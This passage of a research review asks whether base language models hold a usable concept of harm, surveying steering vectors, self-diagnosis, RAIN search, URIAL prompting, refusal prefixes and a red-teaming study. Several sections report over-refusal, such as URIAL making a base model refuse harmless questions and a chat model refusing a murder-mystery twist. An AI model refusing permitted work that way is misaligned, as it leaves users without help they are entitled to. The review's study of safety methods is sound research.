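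Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then settles on a reason. If base models work similarly, this would explain what happened in LLaMA 1. A vector built from harmful requests could push the model towards declining in general, without evoking any idea of harm, and the later layers would then supply the reason most common in its pretraining text. On the internet before ChatGPT, that reason may often have been "I don't know how".

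This explanation is untested, because all six models had gone through post-training, which may have joined the two kinds of refusal. A test could steer a base model with a harm vector and record the reasons given in its refusals. If they mentioned the victim of a burglary for one request and the danger of poisoning for another, the steering would be drawing on knowledge of harm. If every refusal claimed ignorance, even for tasks the model can perform, the vector would probably be producing only a general refusal.

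### Borrowed safety vectors

In *InferAligner*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took safety vectors from the chat-tuned version of Llama 2 and added them to other models from the same family. The results are not strong evidence that a base model can use a concept of harm once another model supplies the vector, because the main tests did not use raw base models. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on finance, medicine or mathematics data, mixed with ordinary conversations so that the models could hold a dialogue. They also tested LLaVA, which accepts images and whose language component had already learned to follow instructions.

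Before steering, the three specialised models gave harmful answers to 31.6% to 38.4% of harmful requests. With the borrowed vectors, the figure fell to zero in all three, and accuracy on finance, medicine and mathematics questions did not change. The method adds the vector only when a detector judges a request to be harmful. The detector uses a direction from the specialised model's own activations, so these models could recognise harmful requests even though their developers had given them no safety training. Pretraining probably taught them much of this ability, though the added conversations may have helped.

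The detector also makes the steering result less informative. Wang and colleagues point out that showing a pre-written refusal whenever the detector fires could have a similar effect to the vector. The fall to zero therefore depends heavily on recognising harmful requests, and is weaker evidence of what the vector does inside the model. Their better evidence for the vector is that the steered models explained why they were refusing, which a general push towards "I cannot" would not readily produce.

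The researchers also tried steering the specialised models with their own directions instead of the borrowed ones. Adding these directions did not reliably reduce harmful answers, while subtracting them did but made the answers vague and sometimes unrelated to the question. Wolf and colleagues had a similar difficulty with the Llama 2 13B base model. In both cases the vector captured a difference between harmful and harmless requests, but steering with it did not make the model refuse.

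## Letting a base model judge its own words

When a vector fails to steer a base model, the researcher may have chosen the wrong direction. Another approach is to ask the model in words whether a piece of text is harmful, then use the answer to decide what the model writes next, without changing its activations. This tests whether the model can apply a concept of harm to text it has not seen before.

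### Asking a model about toxic text

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, put such questions to two families of pretrained models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's T5. GPT-2 learned by predicting the next token, while T5 learned by filling gaps in text. The researchers gave each model a passage in quotation marks, followed by a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?" They then compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

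*p*(threat) = *p*(Yes) / (*p*(Yes) + *p*(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 6% and "No" 2%, the estimate is 75%. The formula ignores all other words, so it works even if the model is more likely to continue with something that isn't an answer.

The researchers tested six attributes, including toxicity, threats and attacks on people's identity. For each, they took the 10,000 passages that Perspective API, an automated scoring tool, rated most likely to have the attribute and the 10,000 it rated least likely. The smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, did no better than chance on any attribute. The largest, with 1.5 billion, averaged 72.7% accuracy, and the 11-billion-parameter T5 averaged 87.3%. The test was fairly easy because it left out most borderline passages and because the researchers used 2,000 labelled examples to choose the cut-off between "Yes" and "No".

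Larger models also needed less explanation. When Schick and colleagues asked about "toxic language" without defining it, the smaller models fell to chance, while the larger ones still did reasonably well. The larger models had evidently learned from pretraining roughly what people call toxic. But accuracy also depended on the format, and it dropped sharply in almost every model when the researchers removed the words "Question:" and "Answer:", which have nothing to do with toxicity.

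### Steering word by word

Schick and colleagues then used this knowledge to steer GPT-2's largest version. Before the model wrote each word, they ran it twice, once on the ordinary text and once with an introduction such as "The following text contains a threat". Any word that the introduction made more likely was suspect, and they reduced its probability by a factor of

e^(λΔ)

where Δ is the word's ordinary probability minus its probability after the introduction, and λ sets the strength. Suppose "hurt" has a probability of 0.10 in the ordinary text and 0.30 after the introduction. Then Δ is −0.20, and with λ = 10 the factor is e^(−2), or about 0.14. The probability of "hurt" falls from 0.10 to about 0.014 before the software rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Words that the introduction makes less likely keep their original weight.

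The researchers tried this on 1,225 prompts known to make many models produce toxic text. With λ = 100, the average share of continuations with an undesired attribute fell from 39.4% to 17.6%, according to Perspective API. Human raters read continuations of 100 of these prompts and found fewer problems but a similar relative drop, from 25.2% to 12.7%. They also rated the steered text as slightly more fluent. *Diagnosing and Debiasing Corpus-Based Political Bias and Insults in GPT2* (2023) reproduced the work on GPT-2 and extended it to insults and political bias.

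This method only requires the model to associate the description of a threat with the words found in threats, so it could work in a model that has learned little about why threats are bad. The model never judges the text. The method also changes one word at a time and cannot remove a sentence that turns out badly.

### How RAIN searches

*RAIN* (Rewindable Auto-regressive INference; Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) lets a model judge its own text and go back to an earlier point in it. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups methods like this, which adjust the choice of words during generation, with prompting and with correcting the text afterwards, because none of them changes the model's weights.

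RAIN builds a reply in fragments of one or more tokens:

1. The model proposes several possible next fragments.
2. The software picks one to explore, using the rule below.
3. The same model reads the conversation up to the end of that fragment and answers a multiple-choice question about whether the assistant's response is harmful. "Harmless" scores +1 and "harmful" scores −1.
4. The software updates the average score of every fragment on the path it explored. The model proposes fragments that could come next, and the software rewinds to the starting point.
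5. After enough rounds, the software keeps the fragment it has explored most and begins again from there.

In step 3, the model answers twice, with the labels A and B swapped the second time, and the software averages the two scores. This keeps a preference for one letter from being counted as a moral judgement, because a model that always chose A would score +1 once and −1 once, for an average of 0.

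The selection rule chooses the fragment with the highest value of

*v* + *c* × *p* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *v* is the fragment's average score so far, *p* is the probability the model gave it, *n* is how often the software has explored it and *N* is the sum of *n* over all the competing fragments. The first term favours fragments that have scored well. The second favours likely fragments that the software has rarely tried, so that one unlucky score does not rule a fragment out. Li and colleagues set *c* to 2.

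Suppose someone asks how to read a neighbour's email, and the model proposes two openings. Opening A, "First, guess the password", has a probability of 0.8. Opening B, "That would invade their privacy", has a probability of 0.2.

| Round | Value of A | Value of B | Explored | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A, the likelier | −1 |
| 2 | −1 + 2 × 0.8 × 1/2 = −0.20 | 0 + 2 × 0.2 × 1/1 = 0.40 | B | +1 |
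| 3 | −1 + 2 × 0.8 × 1.41/2 = 0.13 | 1 + 2 × 0.2 × 1.41/2 = 1.28 | B, with a further fragment | +1 |

If the search stopped here, the software would choose B, which has two visits to A's one. Without the search, the model would have written A four times out of five. But the choice of B depends on the model's scores. If the model had scored A as harmless in round 1, A's value in round 2 would have been 1.80, and the software would have explored A again.

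Li and colleagues write that the model's capacity for alignment is "entirely self-contained". That is nearly true, but RAIN also uses a separate model, Sentence-BERT, to measure how similar fragments are in meaning. Sentence-BERT does not rate harm. RAIN uses its measurements to pass part of each score to similar fragments, which saves time.

### What the search achieved in 2023

The main test used sensitive questions from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and the base versions of Meta's LLaMA and LLaMA-2. GPT-4 judged the replies. As a simpler alternative, the researchers had each model write 500 replies to every question and select the best one itself.

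| Share of replies judged harmless | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary reply | 64.4% | 81.2% | 82.2% |
| Model's favourite of 500 | 64.4% | 81.7% | 88.1% |
| RAIN | 69.3% | 86.6% | 97.0% |

RAIN's most impressive result was with LLaMA 30B, where it cut the share of harmful replies from 17.8% to 3.0% and kept the replies about as helpful. It did roughly as well as training the same model with human or AI feedback.

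LLaMA 30B's ordinary replies were already mostly harmless, which limits how much the search could show. Some may have counted as harmless only because they were dull or confused. The replies that changed are more informative. Asked for the best way to hack someone's computer, an unsteered model recommended software that records keystrokes. With RAIN, it advised against hacking and suggested contacting the owner about any security concerns. A model that writes harmful instructions and then recognises them as harmful has a concept of harm that it can apply, but that concept does not control what it ordinarily writes.

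Some improved replies show less understanding. When someone asked how to crash a plane into a skyscraper, the steered reply was only a stock apology and refusal. A search that rewards harmlessness will select such phrases even if the model has learned nothing about the particular danger.

GPT-4 could be an unreliable judge if it and the search favoured the same safe-sounding phrases. Li and colleagues checked this with ten people, who rated replies from LLaMA-2 13B without knowing which came from the search. The raters judged 89.5% of ordinary replies and 96.6% of RAIN's replies to be harmless, compared with 91.1% and 98.3% for GPT-4. GPT-4 was slightly more lenient but found almost the same improvement. People can also mistake a stock refusal for good judgement, so the check supports the harmlessness rates more than it supports any claim about the model's understanding.

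### A judge that is barely better than a coin

Li and colleagues also measured how often each model's verdicts about harm agreed with GPT-4's.

| Model family | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 52% | 60% | 81% | 84% | – |
| LLaMA-2 | 52% | 61% | – | – | 98% |

The trend with size is clear, but it makes the gains in the 7B models puzzling. If LLaMA 7B is right only 52% of the time, its scores should provide almost no guidance, yet its harmlessness rate rose by 4.9 percentage points.

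Chance may explain part of the gains. Li and colleagues do not give the number of questions, but all the rates in their comparison are consistent with a test of 202. If that is the number, LLaMA 7B gained only ten harmless replies. Two independent sets of 202 replies from an unchanged model would differ by at least that many about 30% of the time. But LLaMA-2 7B gained about eleven, and two gains of this size are less likely to be chance than one.

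Averaging could also help. If a judge is right 52% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of 100 verdicts will be right about 66% of the time. RAIN averages many verdicts on related pieces of text, whereas choosing the best of 500 relies on the verdict for each finished reply. LLaMA 7B starts at a rate of 64.4%, and picking a reply that a 52%-accurate judge had passed would raise that only to about 66%, which is consistent with the lack of improvement in the experiment. But a model's errors are not independent. If it mistakes polite hacking advice for harmless text once, it will probably do so again, and averaging cannot correct that.

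The search might also make replies safer regardless of the scores, because it favours likely fragments while ordinary sampling picks more at random. Running the same search with random scores would show how large this effect is, but Li and colleagues do not report such a test. The method did not help two smaller models, GPT-neo 1.3B and 2.7B, which suggests that search alone is not enough.

The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because Li and colleagues do not say what share of the judged texts was harmful. If the texts were ordinary replies from the same models, a judge that always answered "harmless" would have been right 64% of the time for LLaMA 7B and 82% for LLaMA 30B, so even 81% accuracy would be unimpressive. For LLaMA 30B, the rise in the harmlessness rate from 82.2% to 88.1% is better evidence than the accuracy figure, because a judge that always gave the same answer could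 not have produced it by choosing among finished replies.

The 7B models may also contain more information about harm than their answers show. Tsatsos's probes separated safe from unsafe prompts well in base models of similar size, though those models were newer. For its answers in RAIN to reflect this information, a model must also follow the instruction to compare two options and name a letter. *Mind the Gap* (2024) reports that Llama-2 7B gained nothing from nearly every method of checking its own answers to problems, and suggests that small models lack the necessary skill in following instructions and reasoning. Multiple-choice checking sometimes failed even in models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, while checking with written reasoning worked in all the medium and large models.

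How well a model detects harm also depends on the kind of harm. Threats and insults often contain revealing words, so GPT-2 could detect many of them in 2021. But instructions for breaking into a computer can be polite and cheerful. To recognise them as harmful, a model has to work out what would happen if someone followed them.

### Film reviews as a test of the method

In one experiment, which did not involve harm, Li and colleagues directly compared a base model, LLaMA 7B, with two chat-tuned versions of it, Alpaca and Vicuna. They gave each model the opening words of film reviews and used RAIN to make the rest of each review positive.

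| Model | Positive, ordinary | Positive, RAIN | Gain in points | Share of non-positive reviews removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, base | 62.1% | 82.1% | 20.0 | 53% |
| Alpaca 7B | 72.5% | 94.4% | 21.9 | 80% |
| Vicuna 7B | 64.4% | 89.1% | 24.7 | 69% |

Alpaca started with fewer non-positive reviews, so it had less room to improve. Post-training seems to add little when measured in points, but the last column shows a wider gap. The tuned models may have judged the reviews better or written better alternatives for the search to choose from. The experiment did not separate these two effects.

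We can learn little from these results about how post-training affects judgements of harm, because a review's sentiment is often clear from words like "wonderful" and "boring". But they show that RAIN can work on LLaMA 7B, which answered a multiple-choice question about sentiment well enough to guide a search. The format therefore cannot be the only reason the model did poorly on harm. It probably has some difficulty judging harm in a conversation.

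### Larger and newer base models

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, tested Anthropic's pretrained models, which had up to 52 billion parameters. The models chose between two replies in each of 438 conversations. About half were new, harder cases, mostly about subtle harms. In some of these an evasive reply was the wrong choice, so a model that equated harmlessness with refusing would fail them. Accuracy improved with size, and letting the larger models write out their reasoning improved it significantly. The trend suggested that still larger models would match ones trained specifically on human preferences.

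In another test in the paper, the models had to decide whether an assistant had behaved harmfully or ethically in each of 254 conversations where people had tried to provoke it into harmful behaviour. The person usually behaved badly in both kinds of conversation, so alarming words in the request were a poor clue to how the assistant had behaved. Larger models again did better, and worked examples and written reasoning both helped. The paper appeared within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT transcripts cannot explain the results.

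More recent studies have rarely tested base models larger than this, and studies of smaller ones show that results depend heavily on how the question is asked. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) found that base models judged everyday moral scenarios much less accurately than their chat-tuned versions when asked directly. The base Llama 3.1 8B got 65% of commonsense cases right and Mistral 7B got 67%, but a method that draws labels from the model itself raised these figures to 86% and 96%.

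Numerical ratings seem particularly difficult for base models. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) gave the base and chat-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 4 12B the same text to rate. The chat-tuned model's ratings of reference texts were 2.32 to 2.71 points apart, while the base model's were only 0.45 to 0.50 apart, too close for a useful comparison. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese ethics test, left out models without instruction tuning because they had made many errors in preliminary trials. Such decisions are reasonable, but they leave few direct measurements of base models.

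### Judging without the word "harmful"

Because RAIN asks the model about harm, the experiment cannot show that a base model would consider harm unprompted. But the question does not define harm, and the model has to apply the word to each reply. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) removed that hint in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They had the base and chat-tuned versions of seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, complete sentences. Some ended in "is morally" and others just in "is", after two unrelated sentences about something good and something bad.

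The phrases in each pair differ by only a few words, as in "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". For each phrase, the researchers added up the probabilities of 14 approving words, such as "acceptable", and subtracted those of 14 disapproving ones. For every model, the better phrase scored clearly higher in at least 57 of the 80 moral pairs, with or without the word "morally". Vocabulary may explain some of this success, since "mocking" is an unpleasant word, but the models achieved it without a chat format or any mention of harm.

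The researchers then examined the attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. In all 14 models, the heads that most affected moral answers were about equally important for judgements of manners, prudence, beauty and evidence. Post-training barely changed which heads mattered. The models could tell these standards apart. After five examples, they named the right one for 81% to 92% of the phrases. But the distinction had little effect on their verdicts. When Liga and colleagues removed the direction that marks a phrase as moral from eight of the models, the preference for the better version weakened by only 2% to 11% in seven of them.

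A base model may therefore give a harmful reply a low score in RAIN because the reply seems generally bad. That would often produce the right result, since dangerous advice is usually also illegal, rude or foolish, but it could fail when a reply is bad by one standard and good by another. A researcher could test this with courteous, well-written replies that would hurt someone and rude, clumsy replies that would help. If the base model scored the helpful replies higher, that would be much better evidence that it has a concept of harm.

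Developers can also build the judgement into pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes base models that learned tags for harmful text and could use the probability of such a tag to guide their own search. A safety-pretrained model gave harmful completions to 11% of unsafe prompts, compared with 44% for a standard base model, and its rate was significantly lower than the standard model's even without the search. This shows that a base model can learn to use a concept of harm if its training text is labelled for harm. Ordinary text has no such tags, so the result does not show that standard pretraining would teach the same thing.

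## Guiding base models with prompts, examples and opening words

A base model continues the text it is given, so researchers can also steer it by changing only the text before the answer. Most of the main experiments date from 2021 to 2024, and later studies have repeated some of them on newer base models. The added text usually makes the answers safer, but it may do so by drawing out a concept of harm or by giving the model a careful character to imitate.

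### A polite assistant that never refuses

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues placed fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before the user's request. The assistant in them is always polite, helpful and accurate. It never refuses a dangerous request or resists manipulation, because no user in the conversations makes such a request or tries to manipulate it. Models given this prompt still often avoided harmful behaviour.

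The researchers wrote about fifty pairs of replies for each of several qualities, including harmlessness, and checked which reply in each pair the model favoured. They scored each reply by

log( P(reply | question) / P(reply) )

A long reply is improbable simply because it is long, and dividing by P(reply) corrects for this. With the fourteen conversations in the prompt, the models chose the less harmful reply more often. Accuracy also tended to rise with model size, up to the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters.

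Askell and colleagues also had the models continue 1,000 openings, half of them toxic. Larger models wrote more toxic text without the conversations in the prompt, but when the conversations were included, toxicity seemed to fall as the models grew. The researchers expected larger models to benefit more from the prompt because these models are better at recognising what kind of document they are continuing.

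This work appeared about a year before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT transcripts in the training data cannot explain its results. The models had evidently learned from ordinary text that a courteous, competent helper is unlikely to do harm. But Askell and colleagues doubted that prompts could produce full alignment. They worried that a prompted model might only imitate a blend of what it had read, for example by seeming honest while falsely implying it could book a flight.

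### The same prompt under hostile questioning

The benefit largely disappeared when people actively tried to make the models misbehave. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 paid participants made 38,961 such attempts, without knowing which kind of model they had. The researchers compared four kinds, each in three sizes:

- **Plain:** a pretrained model with one sample conversation to set the format.
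- **Prompted:** a pretrained model guided by the fourteen conversations.
- **Filtered:** the prompted model writes sixteen replies, and a separate model trained on people's choices picks out the least harmful.
- **Preference-trained:** reinforcement learning teaches the model to write replies that the separate model rates highly.

Participants rated their own success about the same against the prompted models as against the plain ones. Filtered models were the hardest to get harmful replies from at every size, though their replies tended to be evasive. Preference-trained models became more resistant as they grew, according to the separate model's harmlessness scores. But those scores favour preference-trained models, which were trained to maximise them, and the participants' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

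Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the prompt looked effective in earlier tests because their fixed openings were less adversarial. Another possible explanation is that the user writes half of the conversation, and each hostile message gives the base model new evidence about what kind of document it is continuing. The prompt's fourteen polite conversations may be enough to keep the assistant in character at the start, but not after several hostile turns. Reviewers also often disagreed about which attempts had succeeded, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

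The filtered models' replies were all chosen from the prompted model's own drafts, so their results show that the prompted model could often write a harmless reply under pressure. But it didn't do so reliably, and a model trained on human judgements had to choose among the drafts.

### Comparing two models token by token

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024) measured how much post-training changes a model's choice of words. They had a chat-tuned model answer 1,000 questions, always writing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model it was tuned from the question and the answer so far, and checked where the base model ranked the token the chat-tuned model chose.

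For Llama 2 7B, the base model ranked the same token first at 77.7% of positions and second or third at another 14.5%. At the remaining 7.8%, which the researchers call shifted, the base model would have been unlikely to choose that token. The share of shifted positions was similar in two other pairs of models. Shifted tokens were mostly stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or parts of refusals and safety warnings, such as "cannot" and "sorry". They were more common near the start of an answer.

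Lin and colleagues take this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that post-training mainly teaches a style of answering. But the method can make a large change in behaviour look small, because the base model always sees the words that the chat-tuned model has already written. Suppose the chat-tuned model refuses to give dangerous instructions in 100 tokens, and the base model ranks "I" and "cannot" low but agrees with the other 98. The measured agreement is 98%, even though the base model on its own might have given the instructions.

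### Three fixed examples

Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour without training. Their prompt, URIAL, has a short description of an assistant followed by three sample questions with carefully styled answers. The description forbids harmful, unethical or dangerous content and allows the assistant to decline. In one sample, a user asks how to hurt a friend who stole money, and the assistant declines, sympathises and suggests going to the authorities.

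Lin and colleagues had OpenAI models score the answers from 1 to 5, judging helpfulness on 800 ordinary requests and safety on 200 harmful ones. In *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025) repeated the test on newer and smaller models. The table gives scores for the base model with only a question-and-answer template, the base model with URIAL, and the chat-tuned model. Lin and colleagues tested the first three models, and Ponce and Etchegoyhen tested the other four.

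| Model | Helpfulness, template | Helpfulness, URIAL | Helpfulness, chat-tuned | Safety, template | Safety, URIAL | Safety, chat-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.05 | 4.22 | 4.10 | 1.57 | 4.29 | 5.00 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.70 | 4.72 | 4.50 | 1.50 | 4.96 | 5.00 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.57 | 4.36 | – | 4.92 | 4.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.64 | 3.99 | 4.80 | 1.95 | 4.79 | 4.93 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 3.97 | 4.42 | 4.51 | 2.08 | 4.98 | 5.00 |
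| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.94 | 2.69 | 4.37 | 2.39 | 3.51 | 4.53 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 1.64 | 2.83 | 3.37 | 2.88 | 3.23 | 1.63 |

In the five larger models, URIAL brought safety close to or above the chat-tuned level. Its effect on helpfulness varied more, and the prompted Llama 3.1 8B remained much less helpful than its chat-tuned version. URIAL helped the two smallest models less. EuroLLM 1.7B's relatively high safety score with the template probably reflects poor text, since 37% of its answers in that condition were unusable, mostly because they contained irrelevant computer code.

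Safety improved greatly only when the prompt dealt with it explicitly. When Lin and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B ordinary sample answers retrieved to match each request, helpfulness rose from 3.05 to 3.98, but safety rose only from 1.57 to 2.17. The prompt did not need an example of refusing, because Llama 2 70B still scored 4.88 for safety with the written rules and a single example about renewable energy.

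The prompt is less reliable in other languages. In Spanish, the prompted Llama scored 3.69 for safety with three examples and 4.85 with twelve, while its chat-tuned version scored 4.93.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, questioned how much of URIAL's success came from the prompt. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, URIAL trailed chat-tuned models in most comparisons. With URIAL, base GPT-4 scored 7.96 on the first turn but 5.04 on the second, while the chat-tuned version scored about 9 on both. Much of URIAL's apparent benefit came from always choosing the most probable token and penalising repetition. With those settings, Mistral 7B (version 0.2) scored 6.52 without examples and 6.99 with URIAL.

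This criticism applies to helpfulness more than to safety. Ponce and Etchegoyhen used similar settings for the base models with and without URIAL, and the larger models still scored only about 2 for safety without it.

A safety score based only on harmful requests can also hide excessive caution. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) reports that URIAL made the OLMo 7B base model treat harmless questions as unsafe and refuse them. With URIAL, the model solved none of the puzzles in one set about flipping coins. But Lin and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B with URIAL handled some harmless requests better than its chat-tuned version, which refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

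### Supplying the start of a refusal

The shortest useful prompt is the first few words of the answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave base and chat-tuned models 330 harmful instructions, began each answer with the opening words of a refusal, and let the models continue. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmful.

| Share of answers judged harmful | No opening supplied | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
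|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 68.6% | 14.4% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, chat-tuned | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 7B, base | 85.4% | 14.1% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 7B, chat-tuned | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Starting the base Llama model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" removed about 97% of the gap in harmful answers between the base and chat-tuned models. With the same opening, the base Gemma model gave fewer harmful answers than the chat-tuned Gemma model did without it. Qi and colleagues explain that text that begins with a refusal naturally continues without complying, so a model should learn this pattern in pretraining.

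Much of post-training's effect on harmful answers could come from making the model begin with a refusal more often. Suppose a base model begins 20% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, and 2.1% of those answers turn out harmful. About 85% of the others must then be harmful to give the overall rate of 68.6%. If post-training raises the share of answers that begin with a refusal to 96%, close to the 96.1% that Qi and colleagues found in the chat-tuned Llama, and the model continues each kind of opening exactly as before, the harmful share falls to 0.96 × 2.1% + 0.04 × 85%, or about 5%.

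But the researchers supplied the same opening for every request, so the model never had to identify which ones were harmful. A model that had learned only how refusals usually continue could do almost as well.

*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) presents a method for transferring one model's safety behaviour to another, and compares it with forcing every answer to begin "I cannot comply with that request because". On adversarial prompts, this forced opening worked about as well as the method's lower-compute setting. According to the paper, the two differed mainly in how often they refused harmless requests.

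Fei and colleagues used a small chat-tuned model to supply words only where the base model was uncertain. In their tests, a large base model's most probable token had a probability below 50% at only 11% of positions, but these included more than 80% of the positions where chat-tuning had substantially changed the preferred token. The small model supplied about 10% of the final text, and the combined answers were much safer than the base model's own. This suggests that base models are often uncertain at the points that post-training changes. It doesn't show that they can recognise harm, because the small model may have determined which requests were refused.

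### A concept or a character

A prompt can make answers safer without changing how any of the model's possible characters would behave. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes a base model as a mixture of the people whose writing it has learned to predict. In simplified form:

P(reply | prompt, request) = Σ P(character | prompt, request) × P(reply | character, request)

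The sum runs over all the characters who might be speaking. In an invented example, a harmful request could get a reply from three of them:

| Character | Replies that are harmful | Chance of speaking, no prompt | Chance of speaking, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who explains anything | 90% | 60% | 4% |
| Careful adviser | 5% | 25% | 95% |
| Troll | 95% | 15% | 1% |

The prompt lowers the share of harmful replies from 69.5% to 9.3%. It does this only by making the careful adviser more likely to be the speaker, and each character behaves exactly as before.

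Several findings fit this account. When Zhao and colleagues gave Mistral 7B the URIAL answers without their questions, it scored 6.94, almost the same as with both. With only the questions, it scored 5.90, lower than with no examples. The model seems to have benefited mostly from seeing how the speaker writes. Lu and colleagues' experiments with the Assistant Axis also suggested that base models already contain helpful human characters. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a model's performance as an assistant before post-training is "pure roleplay".

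Even so, a model may need a concept of harm to play the character well. A careful adviser helps with a murder mystery but declines to help with a murder. The model has to tell these requests apart, and the prompt gives it a reason to act on the difference. If the models also answer harmless requests normally, the safety results with URIAL therefore suggest that some base models have a concept of harm they can apply. The results don't show that the models favour avoiding harm when the prompt doesn't describe a careful speaker.

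### Testing with a cruel character

A researcher could separate these possibilities by describing a kind character and a cruel one equally well. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona by traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Behaviour can vary with the situation, but the values stay consistent. A good test would therefore show each character in one situation, such as working in an office, and then ask about different ones, such as those involving illness or money.

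The two prompts should match in length, number of examples and fluency. Neither should mention safety, rules or refusing. A third prompt, about someone obsessed with punctuality, would show how well the model follows a character description in general.

The situations should also distinguish kindness from a gentle tone. Suppose a man asks for a frank opinion of an investment that would lose him his savings, and a widow asks whether she could have prevented her husband's death, when she could not have. A kind character would be blunt with the man and gentle with the widow. A cruel one might encourage the man and let the widow blame herself. If the model has learned only that kind people use soft words, its kind character will reassure them both.

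If both characters choose the right kind of reply in each case, the model can apply a concept of harm in either direction, depending on the prompt. If the model plays the kind and punctual characters correctly but the cruel one keeps turning helpful, the model leans somewhat towards care. That could come from human writing in general or from developers filtering the pretraining data, so the researcher should repeat the test on a model trained on unfiltered text from before ChatGPT.

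Moskvoretskii and colleagues have already done part of this with their ethical and cruel versions of Alex. They discarded continuations in which the intended character did not show, and comparing how many they discarded for each version would give a first indication of whether cruelty is harder to evoke. A 2025 study of GPT-4o by Wang and colleagues, which Marks and colleagues discuss, gives a reason to think it may not be. The study found an internal feature that strongly controls misbehaviour after training on narrow harmful tasks. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, which suggests that the model had learned to represent such characters before it was trained as an assistant.

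## Why steering can fail on a base model

The right prompt can make a base model's answers much safer, yet adding a steering vector to the same model sometimes has little effect. Suppose a vector makes a chat-tuned model decline to help someone read a neighbour's email, but in the base version it changes nothing or turns the text into nonsense. The base model may have no concept of harm, but there are at least five other explanations, each with different predictions.

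| Explanation | What a researcher should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| The model has no concept of harm | Probes do no better than a word counter on new wording, and no vector, question or prompt gets the model to treat harmful and harmless requests differently |
| The concept is present but not linked to action | The vector changes the model's answer to "Could this hurt someone?" but not whether its text goes on to help |
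| The model keeps no stable speaker to whom the concept could apply | The vector starts to work once the text establishes who is replying |
| The direction is badly estimated or belongs to another model | A vector from better examples, or from the right model, works at the same strength |
| The push breaks fluency before it changes behaviour | As the strength increases, the text becomes incoherent before the model declines more often |
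| The score counts only assistant-style answers | Readers find objections and warnings in the steered text that the score missed |

Several of these problems can occur together. For example, a badly estimated direction needs stronger steering, which is more likely to make the text incoherent.

### Truthfulness as a comparison

If base models were hard to steer in general, vectors for any concept should have little effect on them. Du and colleagues steered several models towards truth and falsehood, including the base Llama-3.1-8B that they had also steered towards refusal. They gave each model four statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, then an unlabelled one for the model to label, such as "The giraffe is a crustacean". The truth direction is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. Adding it should change the model's answer from FALSE to TRUE, and subtracting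 it should change TRUE to FALSE.

To score the result for false statements, let *D* be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. The effect is the share of the possible increase in *D* that steering achieves:

effect = (*D* after − *D* before) / (1 − *D* before)

If steering raises *D* from −0.6 to 0.68, the effect is 1.28 / 1.6 = 0.8. A matching formula applies to true statements. The researchers computed each direction from five collections of statements and tested it on a sixth. The table averages the effects over six test collections.

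| Model being steered | With its own direction | With its base model's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.74 | 0.74 (the same direction) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.66 | 0.66 (the same direction) |
| Mistral-7B, chat-tuned | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The base Llama was about as easy to steer as its tuned versions. Steering effects ranged from 0.61 to 0.83 across the six collections, compared with 0.62 to 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The base direction also worked in both tuned Llama models, where its effect was always within 0.04 of the effect of the model's own direction.

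This is strong evidence against the idea that base models in general can't be steered. The later layers of the base Llama can evidently act on an added vector, and its directions can survive post-training. The weak effect of the base model's refusal direction on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct must therefore come from something about refusal or how the researchers tested it.

The truth test was also easier than a refusal test. The model had to produce only one word, and the four examples showed it what kind of word. It didn't have to maintain a consistent speaker or write a fluent paragraph, and its score didn't depend on whether it sounded like an assistant. The result therefore doesn't rule out explanations based on speakers, fluency or scoring.

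### When the model has to write the answer

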